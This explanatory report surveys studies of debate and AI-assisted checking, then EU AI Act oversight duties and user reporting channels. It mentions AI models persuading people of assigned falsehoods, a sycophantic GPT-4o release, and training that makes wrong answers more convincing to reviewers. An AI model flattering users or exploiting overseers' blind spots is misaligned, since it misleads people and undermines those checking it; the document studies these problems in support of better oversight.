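Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the conversations from Bowman's experiment to see why the chatbot had helped. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model was harmful. But it gives little support to the idea that people succeeded by questioning it closely.

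Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have used a simpler strategy, answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. In a rough calculation, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 57%, as Bowman's participants did alone. If they instead copied the answers they didn't know from a model that was right 57.2% of the time, as Bowman's was when asked directly, they would score between 75% and 76%. Bowman's participants scored 75.4% with the model's help.

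That match shows that people could have done as well without catching any errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves, though it doesn't prove that they used the strategy. The advantage would shrink as models improved. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same person's knowledge would add only about two percentage points, and even less if the model had learned what the person knew.

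The explanation doesn't work for the stories, which nobody had read in advance. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy for the stories.

### Two attempts to help people check

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered three-quarters of the questions correctly.

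In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, a sort of one-round debate. Participants were right 55% of the time before getting any help, according to the extended version by Recchia and colleagues (2025).

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People with the chatbot | 69% |
| People with the chatbot and arguments for both answers | 73% |
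| The model alone | 75% |

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it seemed to help when the model was wrong. This is encouraging for debate, although the researchers had not planned the analysis of those cases. Across both groups, people answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both, so some of them were actually checking what the chatbot told them.

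The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online without AI. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they investigate, which is close to a critique. The group with these suggestions was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every answer would have been right 75% of the time.

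After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. One participant who accepted a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". If an answer contains five true statements and one false one, a person who checks only the true ones will become more confident in the whole answer.

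The suggested questions weren't very good either. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so better suggestions might have helped. Recchia and colleagues also stress that they tested simple methods with lay judges and two-option questions, so their results provide little evidence about longer debates. But they knew of no published study in which such a method helped human judges do better than people who saw only a leading model's answer.

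### Debate with a newer model

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent result for debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people across several experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the basic debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

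With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, who was assigned either the true or the false statement, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Debate therefore helped people correct mistaken beliefs, which Michael's judges rarely had because the stories were new to them. The debaters in this study also had no certified quotations.

The judges still did only slightly better than chance. Carro and colleagues didn't test experts, but debate closed about 28% of the gap between the judges and a hypothetical expert who always chose correctly. The single adviser again argued for an assigned side, so the study doesn't show whether debate works better than asking Claude for its own answer.

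Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not measurably improve accuracy further. Replacing human judges with weaker AI models was unreliable, since debate made some of these models more accurate and others less accurate.

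### Is honest help easier to follow?

Debate depends on the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false argument has to fit all the evidence, while an opponent only needs to expose one contradiction. If that idea is right, more skilled debaters should make the truth easier to find.

Khan and colleagues found that when AI models judged the debates, more persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, and the judges' accuracy rose. With a single adviser, more persuasiveness made the judges less accurate. However, the judges had certified quotations they could trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not detect it.

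When people have nothing to check an AI's advice against, true advice may be no more persuasive than false advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss puzzles about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever of two answers the researchers assigned. The first conversation was about a puzzle the student had felt very sure about. When the model disagreed with students, it persuaded 84% of them if it was arguing for the truth and 57% if it was arguing for a falsehood. On the puzzles students were least sure of, the difference disappeared. In one experiment, the model persuaded them 76% of the time with the truth and 82% of the time with a falsehood, which is not a significant difference.

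This fits Recchia's explanation of the exam results. People resisted false arguments better when they already knew something about the answer, but they most need help when they don't. When students weren't told the right answers, they also didn't learn from experience which assistant to trust. An assistant that had been wrong on four puzzles in a row persuaded 89% of them on the fifth, and one that had been right on all four persuaded 90%. When students were told the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 61% and 95%.

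Debate at least gives the judge an opponent's objections, which Jones's students did not have. But the judge still has to read both sides, wait for the reply, recognise when it succeeds, and be willing to change their mind. In 38% of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, they had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 33%, they had ended the debate before anyone could answer their final reasoning. The honest debater also has to be competent, and in 46% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

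Stronger models may make these conditions harder to meet. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues that tested four kinds of oversight as games between AI models. Debate did best when the gap in ability was equal, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training will tend to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, much as training on approval can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. A debater trained to win could learn to use those mistakes, but its opponent could learn to expose them.

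### A paid judge and a user in a hurry

The judges in the most successful debate studies were unlike ordinary users. Khan's team recruited 30 people, trained them, and kept the 21 who gave the best judgements and explanations. Michael's judges were mostly experienced debaters, and they learned the right answer after each session. Both groups were paid to read carefully and didn't need the answers for their own purposes.

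A user may not have time to read the debate. Khan's transcripts were up to 900 words long, which takes nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Someone with one minute would read little more than the opening arguments and miss most of the replies, which are the main advantage of having two debaters.

Recchia's freelancers had 20 minutes and did no better than if they had simply trusted the AI, so extra time isn't enough by itself. Users have to spend it checking something that can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. An assistant could help a hurried user by showing the one fact on which two models' answers differ, with a link to a source that settles it. For the two medicines, the link might lead to the safety warning on an official label. The user could read the warning in a minute, but would still depend on the models to pick the right fact.

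Paid judges can also skip cases they are unsure about. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. A company could send the other 35% to an expert, and a user could take a doubtful answer to a pharmacist. This works only if people feel unsure when they are likely to be wrong. In the first experiment, Jones's students spent an average of 1.2 minutes on each conversation, out of a possible five. On the puzzles they had been least sure of, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

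## Who is given the duty of oversight, and with what means?

Tools and training help only if someone has the job of using them and the power to act on what they find. The EU's AI Act gives that job to people appointed by organisations. Ordinary users have no duty under the Act to oversee AI, and they have few ways to make anyone respond to a problem they report.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants and some built into medical devices. The rules divide oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system and offers it under its own name, and the deployer, such as a hospital or employer, which uses it.

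The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias.

The deployer chooses the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements cover much of what an overseer needs, but neither article mentions motives, so an employer could appoint the manager who most wants the system's recommendations to go through.

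Awareness of automation bias is also a low standard. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial did worse with flawed advice despite their training in AI. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux imagines an overseer who receives two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad. The company can then record that it has instructed its overseer, but it would have to test that person to learn whether the instructions worked. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every such policy, but accepts that this is slow and expensive.

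The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each person wrongly confirmed 40% of false matches and they judged independently, both would confirm only 16%. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work, where a false match could do great harm.

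A deployer may have to act on what its overseer finds. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

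### What changed in 2026

These oversight duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July. It postponed Articles 14 and 26, without changing their wording, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
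| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes realistic sexual images of real people without their consent | No earlier rule | 2 December 2026 |

Some systems may be exempt from the oversight rules for much longer. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so an employer could buy an unchanged hiring tool in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to appoint an overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

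Article 4 on AI literacy covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required them to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. It now requires them to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, a law firm's summary from before the amendment, national authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 on 3 August 2026. The weaker version took effect a week before that date.

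According to *AI literacy*, the Bundesnetzagentur's guidance for German organisations, a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. The regulator therefore recommends keeping records of any training, although the Act does not require a certificate or a standard course.

Removing the required level of literacy may not weaken oversight much, since lessons on how AI works have not reliably helped people catch errors. Article 26 still requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems.

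### Which users count as overseers?

The Act assigns the duty of oversight by role rather than skill. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's first chapter, shows that a "deployer" can be an individual, but not one using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. If a hospital assigns a nurse to check an AI's treatment advice, that nurse is an overseer. The Act gives the same nurse no oversight duty when they ask a chatbot about a rash at home, although they know just as much about medicine.

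At the 2025 seminar on human oversight, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that overseers can be outside specialists or employees who use the system in their own work. An end-user can therefore be an official overseer, as long as their employer assigns them the task and gives them the training, authority and support to do it.

Patients who use a mental health chatbot are not overseers. One working group described by Langer and colleagues suggested that AI psychotherapy might need a control room where staff could watch conversations and step in. This would give patients an overseer with real power, but strangers might read very private conversations.

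The same group thought parents might oversee AI that children use. Parents have no such duty under the Act and may know little about AI, but they have one advantage over the child because the chatbot's answers aren't aimed at pleasing them. Some products have no deployer. Lauber-Rönsberg gave the example of smart toys and left open what should apply to them.

Users who don't oversee a system can still help the person who does. In the seminar's example of driverless cars, passengers could not control the car but could contact a remote overseer, who might change the route or bring the car to a safe state. The overseer has limited information about what is happening in and around the car, and passengers can supply some of what is missing without being responsible for driving.

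### Where can ordinary users report a problem?

Most users have no remote overseer to call. They can choose among several channels, which differ mainly in whether anyone has to respond.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | The company, sometimes only as data | Nobody, unless the company has promised to |
| Complaint under the AI Act | A national authority | The authority must take it into account but need not open an investigation |
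| Serious incident report under Article 26 | The provider and the authority | The deployer has to file it, so a private user depends on others |
| Bounty | The organiser's judges | The organiser, under its own rules |
| User council | The organisation that set it up | Nobody, unless its rules require a response |

Feedback buttons take the least effort, but a thumbs-down doesn't explain what was wrong. The company may also use it as a training signal without anyone reading the conversation. User feedback helped expose the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but OpenAI decided what to do about it.

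Users' reports now carry more legal weight for one type of harm. Since 2 December 2026, a provider has been banned from selling a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards to prevent such images and "correct observed or reported misuse". A provider that ignored users' reports would therefore find it harder to defend its product, but the ban doesn't oblige it to tell users what happened to their reports.

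Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. If the same company made both the product and the underlying model, as with ChatGPT, the European Commission's AI Office will usually handle the case. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office should say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't. It sends that answer to the national authorities, and the user may never see it.

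Someone who suspects discrimination could also approach a public body that enforces equality law. Under the amended Article 77, such a body can obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority if it needs them for its work. Apple Card customers could compare their credit limits but could not see how the bank had set them. A body with access to the documents has a much better chance of finding the cause of such differences.

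Bounties and councils depend more on the organiser. Twitter's bias bounty drew useful reports, but entrants needed technical skill, and such competitions are temporary. A user council could meet for years and still have no power over a release. Workers have slightly firmer rights. Under the Act, employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace. The Act doesn't let workers veto the system, but member states can give them stronger protection.

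There are few figures on the outcomes of reports. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI has not taken effect, so it has produced no data yet. Li and colleagues chose the social media campaigns they studied partly for their visibility, so those cases can't show how often reports usually lead to a change. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers illegal online content, shows what better records could look like. Online services that store users' content must tell people what they decided about a report, and most must also publish how many reports they received and what action they took.

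### Does user oversight shift the blame?

At the 2025 seminar, Motahhare Eslami argued for treating users as "legitimate and capable auditors", because expert audits often miss harms to the public, particularly to marginalised communities. Eslami presented WeAudit as lasting support for user audits, so that users don't have to start a campaign each time.

Another argument for involving users is that people who have to live with a system's decisions should have a say in what it is for and which risks are acceptable, regardless of how many faults they find. The Act gives them much less. Deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III will have to tell people that AI is helping to make decisions about them, but won't have to consult them about the system's design.

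Critics worry that people given a role in oversight will also be blamed for failures. Laux cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Laux recalls that people first blamed the pilots for two Boeing crashes, although an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the plane down. If trained pilots can be blamed this way, so can a chatbot user whom the company has told to check every answer.

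A nominal overseer can also make a system look safer than it is. Laux points to research in which people trusted an AI system more when they were told that a human was in the loop. If that human can't catch the errors, the trust is misplaced. Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *AI CHAOS!*, similarly warn that badly designed oversight creates illusions of safety and obscures who is accountable. They define an overseer as someone "systematically prepared and empowered" to monitor a system and intervene, but most users have neither that preparation nor that power.

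Supporters of user audits can reply that reporting one fault doesn't make a person responsible for all the others. Someone who smells gas and calls the supplier hasn't agreed to inspect the pipes. Eslami also regards traditional audits as essential, so users would add to experts' work rather than replace it.

This reply works only if the company meets its own obligations. It could instead cut its paid testing and treat a lack of complaints as proof of safety. Portrait AI shows the danger, since few of its many users ever complained publicly about its bias.

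Both sides could accept that users have a right to report problems but no duty to find them. Those who build and deploy the system would then remain responsible for missed faults. Users would still be responsible for deliberate misuse, and for ignoring a danger they recognised and could easily have stopped. The two sides still disagree about how much work a company may ask of people who are not its employees.

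### Pay, harmful material and consent

Students in the WeAudit study spent an average of about 11 minutes on each report. At that rate, a company that received 10,000 reports a month would be getting more than 1,800 hours of work from users, roughly what 11 full-time employees would do in that time.

Not all oversight by users needs to be paid. A customer who complains about a wrong bill wants it corrected and doesn't expect a wage. But when a company asks people to search for faults in its product, they are doing a tester's job, and Anthropic paid the testers in its experiment on dangerous commands. Paying for time is safer than paying for each report, which would reward duplicates and doubtful claims. Payment may attract people with no stake in the system, so a company would still need to recruit people affected by the harm.

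These people may also face the most distressing work. Disabled reviewers were good at recognising demeaning pictures of disabled people, but a company that asks them to find more also exposes them to more insults. It can reduce the harm by warning them about the content, blurring images until they choose to look, and letting them stop without losing pay. A user who comes across an offensive picture by chance can't agree in advance to see it, but the company can at least avoid asking that user to produce more examples as proof.

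Users should not test for some harms. A person who tries to generate sexual images of children to check a system's safeguards could be committing a serious crime. The amending law allows for legitimate red teaming and evaluation where national law provides a defence, but appointed testers with legal advice should do this work. Users should be able to report such material without having to reproduce it.

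The standard for consent is stricter in formal tests than in everyday use. For real-world testing of high-risk systems before release, the Act defines informed consent as voluntary agreement to a particular test after learning everything relevant to the decision. Companies also learn from people who never agreed to a particular test, as OpenAI did when it A/B tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The rule does not appear to cover such tests of products already on the market. Asking for consent to every small change would be impractical, but a company could ask before testing a change in how a chatbot responds to people in distress.

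### What makes a report lead to a repair

A user who notices a fault can help get it repaired only if they report it in enough detail and staff read the report. Suppose 100 users notice a fault, 20 of them report it, ten of the reports contain enough detail to investigate, and staff read half of those. Five reports could then lead to a repair. Teaching users to notice twice as many faults would raise that number to ten, if everything else stayed the same. Staff could also raise it to ten by reading all the usable reports, which would require nothing more of users.

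With the user's permission, the institution can make reports more usable by automatically attaching the prompt, the output and the system's version. How long the institution keeps logs also matters, because a person refused a job may take months to suspect the software. The Act's minimum of six months could be too short for such cases.

After a user reports a fault, somebody has to repeat the user's test and decide what caused the fault. That person needs technical knowledge, time, and access to someone who knows the subject. To act on the findings, they also need the authority to pause a feature or delay a release, or direct contact with someone who has it.

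A user who reports a fault should receive an answer with a reason, even when the company rejects the report. A reply such as "we ran your prompt 50 times and the fault did not recur" gives the user something to challenge. A right to appeal to someone outside the product team would help when the company has a financial reason to disagree. If the company published how many reports it received, reproduced, rejected and acted on, outsiders could see whether the reporting channel works.

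An institution can also test its reporting channel. It could submit 100 realistic reports of known faults through the form users see, without warning the staff who handle them, and count how many reach someone who can order a repair. If only five do, the institution should fix the channel before asking users to report more.
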